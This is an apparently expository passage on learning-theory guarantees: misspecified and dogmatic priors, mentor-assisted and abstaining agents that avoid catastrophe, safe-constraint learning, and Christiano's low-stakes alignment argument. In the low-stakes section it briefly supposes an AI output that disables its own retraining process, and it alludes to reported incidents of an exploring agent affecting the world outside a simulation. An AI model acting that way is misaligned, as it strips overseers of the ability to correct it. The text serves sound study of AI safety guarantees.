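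The limit is provably tight in the worst case, up to a constant factor. For some priors, the loss is about H²ε/2, which is 5 in the example where the limit is 20. This lower bound requires many more actions than steps and an ε far below 1/H.

With few actions, a simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. The regret of a fixed agent lies between 0 and H in every environment, so averaging it over one prior instead of another changes the result by at most Hε. The regret of Thompson sampling with a slightly wrong prior is therefore at most its Bayesian bound under that prior, plus Hε. For ten doses, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this is about 107 + 1, compared with 2,000 from the general formula. With thousands of actions, the first term exceeds H and the argument gives no information. Whether a small error in the prior is dangerous therefore depends heavily on the number of actions.

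### Learned models in place of priors

Newer versions of Thompson sampling replace the prior with a neural network trained on earlier tasks. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) train a sequence model to predict the next outcome of an action from the previous ones. Before each decision, the algorithm uses this model to fill in every outcome it has not observed, for every action, and then chooses the action with the best average in the completed table. If the model is exactly right, this is equivalent to Thompson sampling. If it is not, the average regret per decision is at most

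$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{K\,d}{2}},$$

where d is the excess prediction loss, which measures how much worse the model predicts an action's whole sequence of T outcomes than the true distribution would.

The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second does not. With two doses, a million patients and d = 0.0001, the first term adds up to about 833 over the deployment and the second to 10,000. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to contextual bandits, where each patient comes with data such as age and weight. Their penalty is √(2D), where D is the excess loss summed over all actions, and it does not shrink with time either.

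Cai and colleagues explain that more data does not remove the error because the model screens out actions that look unpromising from the start. The agent then gathers no data on those actions, so nothing corrects the model's estimate of them. Their paper supports this with an example in which the regret per decision stays constant however long the run, so the lasting penalty isn't merely a weakness of the proof.

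Their experiments are more encouraging. In simulations with a known true prior, a well-trained sequence model came close to Thompson sampling with that prior. A hospital can't compute the penalty for its own case, though, because d depends partly on how well the true distribution would predict the outcomes of past patients, which nobody knows. It can still measure how well two models predict those outcomes and use the losses to rank them.

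### Priors that prevent their own correction

A bad prior can permanently prevent an agent that plans ahead from correcting it. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI can be dogmatic even though its prior gives positive weight to every computable environment.

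Their construction starts with any computable policy π and an ordinary prior of this kind, whose weighted average of all environments they call ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from π. The new "dogmatic" prior combines the two:

$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

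While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so its belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If the greatest possible value is 1, departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), because ν would then give no reward. The agent therefore always follows π if π's expected value is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that any departure leads to Hell, and it follows π unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

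In this example, every environment keeps at least 0.5% of its original weight. Such a change would add at most a constant number of errors in pure prediction, because the predictor sees the truth whatever it guesses, but an acting agent sees only the results of what it does. The agent also learns to predict its own policy's rewards correctly, so comparing its forecasts with its results would not reveal the problem.

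Leike and Hutter find that a dogmatic prior can make an agent keep pulling any bandit arm with a nonzero expected reward. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture. The adapted proof pairs each environment with a modified copy that punishes any departure from the policy π, and gives the copy much more prior weight.

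The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls this behavior "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that thinks lifting its left arm may well send it to Hell never lifts the arm, and so never learns that the fear was unfounded.

The earlier choice between a familiar action and an untried one shows how a wrong prior affects a Bayesian bound. Here the familiar dose earns 0.5 per patient, and the new one either earns 1 or permanently closes the hospital on its first use. Let q be the prior probability that the new dose is good. Over a long run, an agent that maximizes expected reward tries the new dose only if q is above one half. Using the familiar dose provides no information about the new one, so an agent that starts with q below one half never tries the new dose.

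| q | The agent's choice | Regret if the new dose is good | Regret if it is disastrous | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Never tries the new dose | 500,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.999 | Uses it immediately | 0 | 500,000 | 500 |

Both agents easily meet a Bayesian regret bound of 1,000 over a million patients. If the agents' priors are wrong, the first agent misses a better treatment, while the second closes the hospital.

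Thompson sampling doesn't get stuck the way the first agent does, because at every step it acts on the hopeful model with probability q. With q = 0.001, the probability that it has tried the new dose is 63% after 1,000 patients and more than 99.99% after 10,000. If the fear was justified, it almost certainly closes the hospital. The bandit theorems for Thompson sampling don't cover this case, because the harm carries over to later patients.

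A paranoid agent isn't reliably safe, either. The construction works for any computable policy that earns enough recorded reward, including a harmful one. An agent could keep giving a dose that kills 5% of patients because it is convinced that stopping would be worse.

Leike and Hutter discuss extra exploration as a remedy. The algorithm BayesExp adds it, and the average gap between its value and the best available value goes to zero whichever universal prior it starts with. But it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests an early learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and forces it to try actions it predicts will be harmful. This is safe only if the operator already knows which of those predictions are wrong.

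The Bayes-optimal policy does, however, approach the best possible value if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes and every environment in the class is an ergodic Markov decision process, where the agent can always get back to any state. No hypothesis in such a class contains a Hell, so the agent has no reason to guard against one.

### Bounds that hold in every environment

Some theorems for Thompson sampling avoid the problem of a small p because they hold in every environment of a class. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard ones assume diffuse priors, which spread belief widely enough that each action gets enough trials. A uniform prior on each dose's success rate is an example. A developer who cites such a theorem should therefore be using a diffuse prior, not one tuned to earlier hospitals.

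Cai and colleagues explain why these theorems don't contradict the results on poor priors. The classical guarantees fix an environment and let the horizon grow, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. The worst-case results allow a different, harder environment for each longer horizon, possibly one with less prior weight. A hospital has one horizon and one environment, so it can't assume that its deployment is long enough for the data to outweigh the prior.

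Diffuse priors seem to add little regret on average. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies problems where the reward depends linearly on d features of the action, with noise of standard deviation σ. Its bound on the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling over T steps is the sum of an initial exploration term, which grows with the width of the prior, and a later term of order σd√T, which does not. With ten features, σ = 1, actions of length at most 1, and a million steps, the later term is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Widening the prior's standard deviation in each direction from 1 to 10 raises the initial term from about 32 to about 320.

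That is a good trade if only total regret matters. But the initial regret comes from very poor actions that the agent has to try before it has learned about all d features. With a wide prior, the worst of these actions can be very bad. For a dosing agent, these early trials would be the ones most likely to injure someone.

Experiments also suggest that moderate errors in a prior often do little harm. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) varied the mean, shape and width (from 0.1 to 1) of a Gaussian prior and found nearly the same regret each time. These tests provide little evidence about priors that are confidently wrong, because a Gaussian prior gives some weight to every possible value and the tests covered what the paper calls reasonable variations.

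As noted earlier, a bound B that holds in every environment also holds on average under every prior:

$$\int \mathbb{E}_M[R_T]\,d\mu(M) \;\le\; \int B\,d\mu(M) \;=\; B.$$

The converse fails for an agent tuned to one prior, as both agents in the hospital example show. This is easy to miss when a theorem holds "for any prior". For example, Liu and Li cite the result that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most of order √(KT) for any prior. The theorem assumes that the agent uses the same prior that defines the average, so changing the prior also changes the agent. If one fixed agent met the bound under every prior, it would also meet it in every environment, because a prior can put all its weight on one environment.

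A Bayesian bound still has a clear meaning for anyone who holds the prior. A developer who believes the prior expects a regret of at most 1,000, and should assign a probability of at most 10% to a regret of 10,000 or more. The developer can coherently base its own decisions on this judgment, and anyone deciding under uncertainty needs some judgment of this kind. The hospital has to ask whether it shares the developer's judgment. If it has already seen resistant bacteria, it may consider them 200 times as likely as the developer did, and the limit cB is then 200,000.

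### When every hypothesis is false

So far the true environment has usually had at least a little prior weight. The assumption that it is among the agent's hypotheses is called realizability, and infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without it. Simchowitz and colleagues mention the informal view that a "grain of truth" in the prior is enough over a very long horizon, because Bayesian algorithms should eventually converge to the best policy. This can fail for agents that plan ahead in environments with traps, as with the dogmatic priors, but it is reasonable for Thompson sampling in ordinary bandits. If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however much data arrives.

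In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out how Thompson sampling behaves with two actions, normally distributed rewards and two false models. If one model fits the data better whichever action the agent takes, the agent comes to believe it, and does well if the right action is best under that model. In an invented example of the other cases, dose A is truly better, and an agent considers either models 1 and 2 or models 3 and 4.

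| | Average benefit of dose A | Average benefit of dose B | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Model 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |

Models 1 and 2 each correctly predict the effect of the dose they recommend but underestimate the other dose. Data from dose A favor model 1, and data from dose B favor model 2, so the agent eventually settles on one model, and the prior and early luck determine which. If the agent settles on model 2, it gives nearly every patient dose B, and the regret is about 0.1 per patient, or 100,000 over a million patients.

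Models 3 and 4 each overstate the benefit of the dose they recommend. An agent acting on model 3 gives dose A, observes less benefit than the model predicts, and shifts toward model 4. It then gives dose B, again observes less benefit than predicted, and shifts back. With these numbers it uses each dose half the time in the long run, so its regret is about 50,000 over a million patients. In both examples regret grows in proportion to T, so no sublinear bound can hold.

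Dai and colleagues expect that an agent with many models will more often settle on one or a few of them than keep mixing them all. A hospital that watched the agent's choices could at least see endless switching. It would see no sign of error in an agent that had settled on model 2, because that agent's predictions for the dose it keeps giving are correct.

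## Theorems that do bound catastrophe

An agent that learns only from the results of its own choices gets no sign of its error once it has settled on a false model. Learning this way is also dangerous if a choice can be fatal. Researchers have still proved bounds on catastrophe by giving the agent an extra source of information or protection. The table lists four kinds of theorem that could support a claim about catastrophe.

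| What the agent can do | What the theorem bounds | Main assumption | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a mentor | The chance of catastrophe in excess of the mentor's own | An action that is safe in one situation is about as safe in similar ones | Very many questions |
| Abstain | Total regret, when a single loss can be arbitrarily large | Abstaining is always safe | Lost benefit in unfamiliar cases |
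| Start from actions known to be safe | The chance of ever breaking a safety constraint | Measurements on safe actions show which others are safe | Slower improvement, and sometimes none |
| Explore where mistakes do no harm | The chance of catastrophe per decision after exploration | Someone can guess roughly which inputs are dangerous | A realistic simulation, or reviewers for every trial |

### Asking a mentor

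Plaut and colleagues, in their paper on avoiding catastrophe, let the agent ask for help. In the chemical plant, the agent would see an input x_t at each step, such as the temperature and pressure. It then either picks an action y_t itself or asks an experienced operator, the mentor, whose fixed policy π^m supplies the action. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Regret is

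$$R_T \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on these inputs minus the agent's. If the mentor's chance is 99.9% and the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance is 98.9%.

The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, since people can see whether a plant exploded but not how likely an explosion was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and the number of questions has to be sublinear in T so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

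To use an answer more than once, the agent has to carry it over to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this possible local generalization. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If L = 1 and two inputs are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's action from one input to the other raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points.

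### Why asking is not enough

An agent that asks its mentor a sublinear number of questions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected regret of any such algorithm goes to 1 as the time horizon T grows.

Their proof uses two actions and inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a range it divides into f equal sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, and knowing which one it is gives no information about the other sections. The wrong action is harmless at a section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability L/(2f), the most that local generalization allows.

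Suppose L = 1, the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, and there are 10,000 sections. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 of them, so it has to guess there and takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. On average, each wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

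The number of sections has to be well above the number of questions but well below T. With a million sections, each error would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

### Policies that are simple enough to learn

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that this policy belongs to a class Π that the agent knows. This is a realizability assumption about the mentor's behavior, not about the whole environment. The class must also satisfy one of two conditions.

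One is a finite Littlestone dimension. For policies with two actions, this dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best deterministic learner, if the learner sees the right action after each guess and some policy in the class is always right. A class of 1,000 policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 9, because a learner can follow the majority of the policies that have made no mistakes yet, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

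Some very simple classes fail this condition, such as the rules "open the relief valve if the pressure is above θ" for every θ between 0 and 1. An adversary can always choose a pressure in the middle of the range that could still contain θ and make the learner's guess wrong, so the number of mistakes has no limit.

The other condition is a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. It is 1 for the valve rules, since no threshold opens the valve at the lower of two pressures and leaves it shut at the higher. Inputs are σ-smooth if the adversary can choose only the distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution gives no region more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, a region that covers a millionth of the range gets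 a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so the adversary cannot keep closing in on θ.

### The algorithm and its price

The algorithm first replaces Π with a finite list of policies that approximates it and gives each policy the same weight. It then repeats these steps:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, use the answer, and lower the weight of every policy on the list that disagrees with it.
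2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. Look for a stored input, within a distance r of the current one, for which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask the mentor and store the answer.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, meaning steps on which the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The distance check limits the cost of each mistake to Lr. For inputs with n features, the algorithm sets r = T^(−2/(2n+1)), and the number of mistakes is then of order T^(1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent makes more mistakes over a longer deployment, but the cost of each falls faster than their number grows. With d the Littlestone or VC dimension, the theorem for two actions is

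$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \in O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\right),$$

and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again up to constants and logarithms. (The factor 1/σ does not apply under the Littlestone condition.) The regret is therefore subconstant. Plaut and colleagues also prove the same bound for the sum of the excess chances of catastrophe.

The table gives the main factors for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

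| Features n | Mistakes | Cost per mistake | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten features, the agent asks the mentor on most steps and still has only a weak guarantee, which becomes vacuous once the theorem's factor of log T (about 14 here) is included. Even without this factor, bringing the regret down to 1% would take 10⁴² steps. The number of features is in the exponent because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of possible inputs, and each added feature increases the number of regions in that space.

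### Earning reward in a process with traps

So far the agent has only had to avoid catastrophe, which it could perhaps do by shutting the plant down. In their paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues require the agent to earn reward too. The environment is a Markov decision process with traps, no resets and possibly infinitely many states. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and what the mentor would have earned on its own path, so it includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

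Their proof uses three reductions. Each shows that an algorithm with one guarantee yields an algorithm with another.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Take a standard algorithm that sees the mentor's action after every step and makes at most d mistakes. If it asks with probability k/T at each step and learns only from those answers, it makes at most dT/k mistakes on average. Asking on 1% of steps multiplies the limit by 100.
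2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** Add the distance check, with a threshold ε. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe, so the total excess is at most LεdT/k.
3. **From few catastrophes to high reward.** If the total excess is at most R in every problem that satisfies local generalization, the same algorithm has a regret of at most (T + 1)R in the Markov decision process.

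The last reduction works because the agent never sees the payoffs. Its behavior doesn't depend on them, so the bound on catastrophe holds for every suitable definition of the payoffs. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that measure how far the agent's states drift from the states the mentor would have reached. If the total drift is at most R, the agent loses at most R in expected reward at each step from being in worse states. Action-based regret adds at most another R over the whole run.

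With the best choice of k and ε, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. Both are sublinear for every n, but for n = 10 and T = 10¹², ignoring constants, the average loss is still about 0.28 per step, where the maximum reward per step is 1, and the agent asks the mentor on about 28% of steps. If the mentor is optimal, the earlier inequality for traps limits the chance of falling into a complete trap in the first half of the run to 57%. Reducing the average loss to 0.01 would take about 10⁴⁴ steps.

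Plaut and colleagues describe these bounds as "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of examples from the mentor to help considerably, because the agent would not have to ask questions across the whole space. Earlier results with mentors, including work on delegative reinforcement learning, avoid the dependence on n by assuming finitely many states, but their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states.

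### Abstaining

A manufacturer with 100,000 deployed agents may be unable to provide a mentor for each. *Learning When Not to Learn* replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. For each input, the agent either abstains and earns 0, or commits to following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The origin represents the most familiar input, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

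An ordinary bandit algorithm begins by trying every action, and here a single trial can make the expected regret infinite. Suppose the chance that an input lies at distance s or more is 1/s, for every s ≥ 1, and that committing at distance s earns 1 − s. An agent that always commits on its first input has infinite expected regret, because the average distance is infinite. The first trial loses less than 1 in half of all runs, but more than a million in about one run in a million. The paper proves the same result for every input distribution with an infinite average distance. The argument also covers agents that commit first with a fixed probability or after a fixed number of rounds.

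Its algorithm limits trials to a trusted region around the origin:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin, cut it into small cubes, and always abstain outside it.
2. Within the ball, commit whenever an input falls in a cube that might still be beneficial, and record the reward.
3. Once a cube's average reward is so low that committing there is almost certainly harmful, abstain in that cube for the rest of the run.

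For a million steps the radius is 13.8, so a single trial costs at most about 14L. The agent still makes many harmful trials, because it gives each cube the benefit of the doubt. With two features, the region contains about 600,000 cubes. The expected regret is at most of order

$$\frac{(L+\sigma^2)\,T\,(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}} \;+\; \bar{\nu}(\ln T)\,T,$$

where σ now measures the noise in the rewards, and ν̄(ln T) is the share of inputs outside the ball. The second term is the benefit that the agent may lose by abstaining there. If 1% of patients fall outside the ball, it is 10,000 over a million patients.

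Always abstaining has a regret of at most T, because committing never earns more than 1. The algorithm's bound is therefore useful only if it is below T. With the constants and L + σ² set to 1, the first term drops below T after about 24 million steps for one feature and about 10²⁰ steps for two.

If all inputs are far from past data, no algorithm does well. Suppose there are T steps, every input lies at distance T, and committing earns either 1 everywhere or 1 minus L times the distance. The agent can learn which is true only by committing. In the bad case, a single commitment loses about LT. In the good case, an agent that never commits misses a reward of T. With L = 1 and a million steps, every algorithm has an expected regret of about 500,000 or more in at least one of the two cases, much as in Heaven or Hell. An agent that always abstains is safe but learns nothing. *When Can Safe Controllers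 Adapt?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the regret from such caution for controllers that must be safe in both of two possible systems. If a controller fails to commit with probability q, its regret is at least q times the reward it forgoes by not committing.

A hospital considering such a theorem should check what abstaining means. Withholding a drug from a patient in septic shock can be fatal, so for a dosing agent the safe option would usually be deferring to a doctor. The hospital should also check the radius, which grows with T. In this model a loss counts as catastrophic only relative to the length of the deployment, so a longer deployment justifies riskier trials. The paper acknowledges that it does not cover errors that are irreparable however long the agent runs.

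### Constraints that hold at every round

Some safety requirements set a limit that the agent must never exceed, such as a maximum pressure. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) models such a requirement as f*(a, x) ≤ 0, where a is the action and x is the context. The agent does not know f*, but it knows a class of functions that contains f*, and it gets a noisy measurement of f* after each action. It also knows from the start some actions that are safe in every context. Regret compares the agent's loss with that of the best single action that is safe in every round.

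Suppose a drug raises a toxicity marker by an unknown amount per milligram, at most 1 unit, and the total rise must not exceed 10 units. Doses up to 10 mg are then safe from the start. After some measurements, the agent concludes that the rise is between 0.4 and 0.5 units per milligram. It keeps two sets of doses:

- The pessimistic set contains the doses that are safe under every remaining possibility, here up to 20 mg.
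- The optimistic set contains the doses that are safe under at least one remaining possibility, here up to 25 mg.

An ordinary learning algorithm recommends a dose from the optimistic set, say 24 mg. The agent scales it down to 20 mg, gives that dose, and uses the new measurement to narrow the range. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, every dose in the deployment is safe. For linear losses and a linear constraint like this one, the regret is also of order (d/b)√T log(T/(dδ)), where d is the number of dimensions of the action and b is the size of the initial safe set.

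Making δ much smaller loosens the regret bound only modestly. For T = 1,000,000 and d = 1, reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a billion lowers the permitted chance of any violation from 3% to 3 in a billion, while the logarithm in the regret bound less than doubles. But the guarantee no longer applies if the marker rises faster at high doses than any function in the class allows.

The agent also needs an informative starting set. If the only dose known to be safe is zero, the agent can give only that dose, and it learns nothing about the drug because the marker doesn't rise whatever the drug does. Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this. In some problems, the agent can learn everything about the actions it knows are safe and still be unable to show that any other action is safe. If all those known safe actions are worse than the best action by at least c, the agent's regret is at least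 cT. A plant whose instruments show nothing unusual until it explodes would pose the same problem.

The constraint depends only on the current action and context, and Sridharan and Yoo leave processes with states to future work. An antibiotic dose can be well within the limit for one patient and still contribute to resistance in the ward.

### Cumulative violation

Many theorems about constraints bound only cumulative violation, the sum of the violations over the whole run. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2025) cites such results, with both regret and cumulative violation of order √T. All of the violation can come at the start, as can the deaths that the developer's regret bound permits.

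Sridharan and Yoo show how the two guarantees differ in their setting. If the agent gives the recommended dose from the optimistic set without scaling it down, they can bound the sum of f*(a_t, x_t), but the agent may still exceed the limit many times. The sum can hide violations because f* is negative when the agent stays below the limit. If 99 patients are each 0.01 below the limit and one is 0.99 above it, the sum is zero. Adding up only the positive values prevents this cancellation, so it is worth checking whether a theorem does so.

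A cumulative bound on violations is sometimes the strongest guarantee possible. In Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues' *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, an adversary can change the constraint every round and the agent learns it only after acting, so no agent could reliably obey it. The theorem is useful if violations are small and repairable, such as going slightly over a budget, but not if one violation can destroy the plant.

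### Exploring where mistakes do no harm

An agent can also make its catastrophic mistakes before deployment. The blog post *Online Learning 2* describes Jessica Taylor's idea for bandits with catastrophes, in which the arms are candidate policies. During an exploration phase, the agent can choose catastrophic arms freely because it acts in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate what it proposes. It then selects one arm for deployment.

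Each arm's payoff is its reward minus C/τ, where C is the chance of catastrophe per decision and τ is a very small number, the risk tolerance. The post assumes that at least one arm has no risk. If rewards lie between 0 and b, that arm's payoff is at least zero, so an arm within ε of the best one has a payoff of at least −ε. Its chance of catastrophe therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \;\le\; \tau\,(b+\varepsilon).$$

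With b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1τ per decision. For τ = 10⁻⁶, this adds up to more than 1 over a million decisions, so it gives no useful bound on the risk for the whole deployment. For τ = 10⁻⁹, the total is about 0.1%.

A standard bandit algorithm would need far too many trials for this, because a rare danger almost never shows up on ordinary inputs. The number of trials grows as (b + 1/τ)², or about 10¹⁸ for τ = 10⁻⁹. Taylor proposes testing each arm on inputs that are likely to cause catastrophes, and capping the penalty to keep the range of payoffs small. The agent does not know which inputs these are, but it has a guess with a "grain of truth": among the inputs on which an arm would cause a catastrophe, the guess gives each one at least 1/a of its true probability. The factor (b + 1/τ)² then becomes (b + a(b + ε))², which is about 12,300 for a = 100. This no longer depends on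 τ, so the designer can demand a much lower risk without more trials.

The post calls its requirements "very tricky to meet". Someone has to supply a guess with a grain of truth for every arm, including arms that fail in ways nobody has thought of. The agent also has to know how often each input will occur in deployment. And if the agent can affect the world outside the simulation, exploration is no longer harmless, as in the incidents Anthropic reported.

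### When the mentor or the similarity judgment is wrong

One advantage of the mentor theorems over the ordinary regret bounds discussed earlier is that nobody has to put a number on each kind of harm. The agent never uses the payoffs, so the guarantee covers any catastrophe for which local generalization holds. If the mentor avoids giving overdoses and exposing medical records, the agent inherits both kinds of caution.

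The guarantee also doesn't protect against the mentor's own errors. Suppose the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion at each step. Over a million steps, the mentor has about a 37% chance of avoiding an explosion, and an agent with a regret of 0.01 may have only a 36% chance. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that if an application has no reliably safe mentor, it may be better not to use AI for it.

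With a very bad mentor, a small difference of products is little assurance of safety. If the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1%, an agent that is certain to cause one has a regret of 0.01. In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues instead subtract the logarithms of the two products, which compares them as a ratio. The agent's regret would then be infinite. Their paper on irreversible dynamics also uses logarithms, but its bound contains a factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the smallest possible payoff. If the worst action leaves a 0.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, this factor is 1,000.

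The theorems also treat the mentor's policy as fixed. A doctor who has to answer 251,000 questions, as in the example with two features, will probably answer some of the later ones less carefully than the first. If the answers change, the agent no longer has a fixed policy to learn, and the theorems do not apply.

The other weak point is how the agent judges similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, however, a measure of distance based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. The agent needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant example, though it does not need to know the right way to represent its inputs. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing this distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

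They also show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible in general, even with smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension.

A small, steady error rate in the detector is enough to undo the guarantee. Suppose the detector treats a dangerous new input as familiar once in 100,000 steps, and half of these errors cause an explosion. Over a million steps, the plant's chance of survival is about 0.7%. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run without resets, includes the general result: if the risk per step always stays above some positive number, the chance of survival goes to zero as the run gets longer. To show with 95% confidence that the detector makes such errors less than once in a million steps, the operator would need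 to test it on about three million representative inputs and find no errors.

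## Claims that continued training keeps an AI system aligned

A small, steady error rate eventually becomes fatal if nobody corrects the errors. Some alignment researchers therefore propose to keep training an AI system for as long as people use it, so that each new kind of mistake becomes training data. They call a system aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and they argue that continued training keeps a deployed system close to an aligned one. The argument relies on a regret bound whose comparator is the aligned system.

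### Low-stakes alignment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out this argument in 2021 under the name low-stakes alignment. A system makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the total utility that people can expect if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes every decision after that. Two numbers describe the stakes:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, which is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two outputs.
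- k is the latency, the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved. Here ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before its developers retrain it, and a situation is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

U_t includes everything that follows from a decision. If an output destroys a hospital or disables the retraining process, the full loss counts toward ρ. Standard regret lacks this protection, which is why it left out the resistant bacteria in the antibiotic example. A trap makes ρ so large that the bound is vacuous, so the low-stakes condition serves the same purpose as recoverability in earlier theorems.

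### From gradient descent to the bound

Take k = 1. Let y_t be the system's output at step t and y*_t the output an aligned system would have given in the same position. Because U_t assumes that an aligned system takes over after step t, the expected total shortfall is a sum over single decisions, as in the earlier argument about traps:

$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

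The first term on the left is the utility from an aligned system throughout, and the second is the utility people actually get.

Online gradient descent can keep this sum small. Let θ_t be the system's parameters at step t, ℓ_t(θ) the expected shortfall of a system with parameters θ, and g_t the gradient of ℓ_t at θ_t. After each decision, training changes the parameters to θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg_t, where η is the step size. The squared distance to a fixed aligned comparator θ* is then

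$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\!\cdot\!(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), the shortfall ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) is at most g_t·(θ_t − θ*). A large shortfall therefore pulls the parameters toward θ*, and this cannot go on forever because a distance is never negative. With D the starting distance and G the largest gradient, adding up all T steps gives

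$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta^*)\big] \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2} \;=\; DG\sqrt{T} \quad\text{for } \eta=\frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}.$$

Gradients scale with the size of the losses, so the bound is of order ρ√T. For longer latencies, Christiano multiplies this bound by k, but convex theory allows a smaller factor of √k. If developers retrain after every k decisions, each batch acts as one round with a loss of at most kρ. There are T/k rounds, so the bound is of order kρ√(T/k), or ρ√(kT).

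### What is proved and what is conjectured

The result for convex losses and an exact objective is a theorem. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Christiano conjectures that the system should have low regret compared with the best model that training can find, because any weakness of gradient descent limits the aligned model as well as the actual one. Christiano considered the experiments known at the time broadly consistent with this conjecture.

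The theorem also uses a fixed comparator, but the relevant aligned system becomes more capable as the real one does. Christiano expects that comparing the real system with a single aligned model from the end of training would be good enough.

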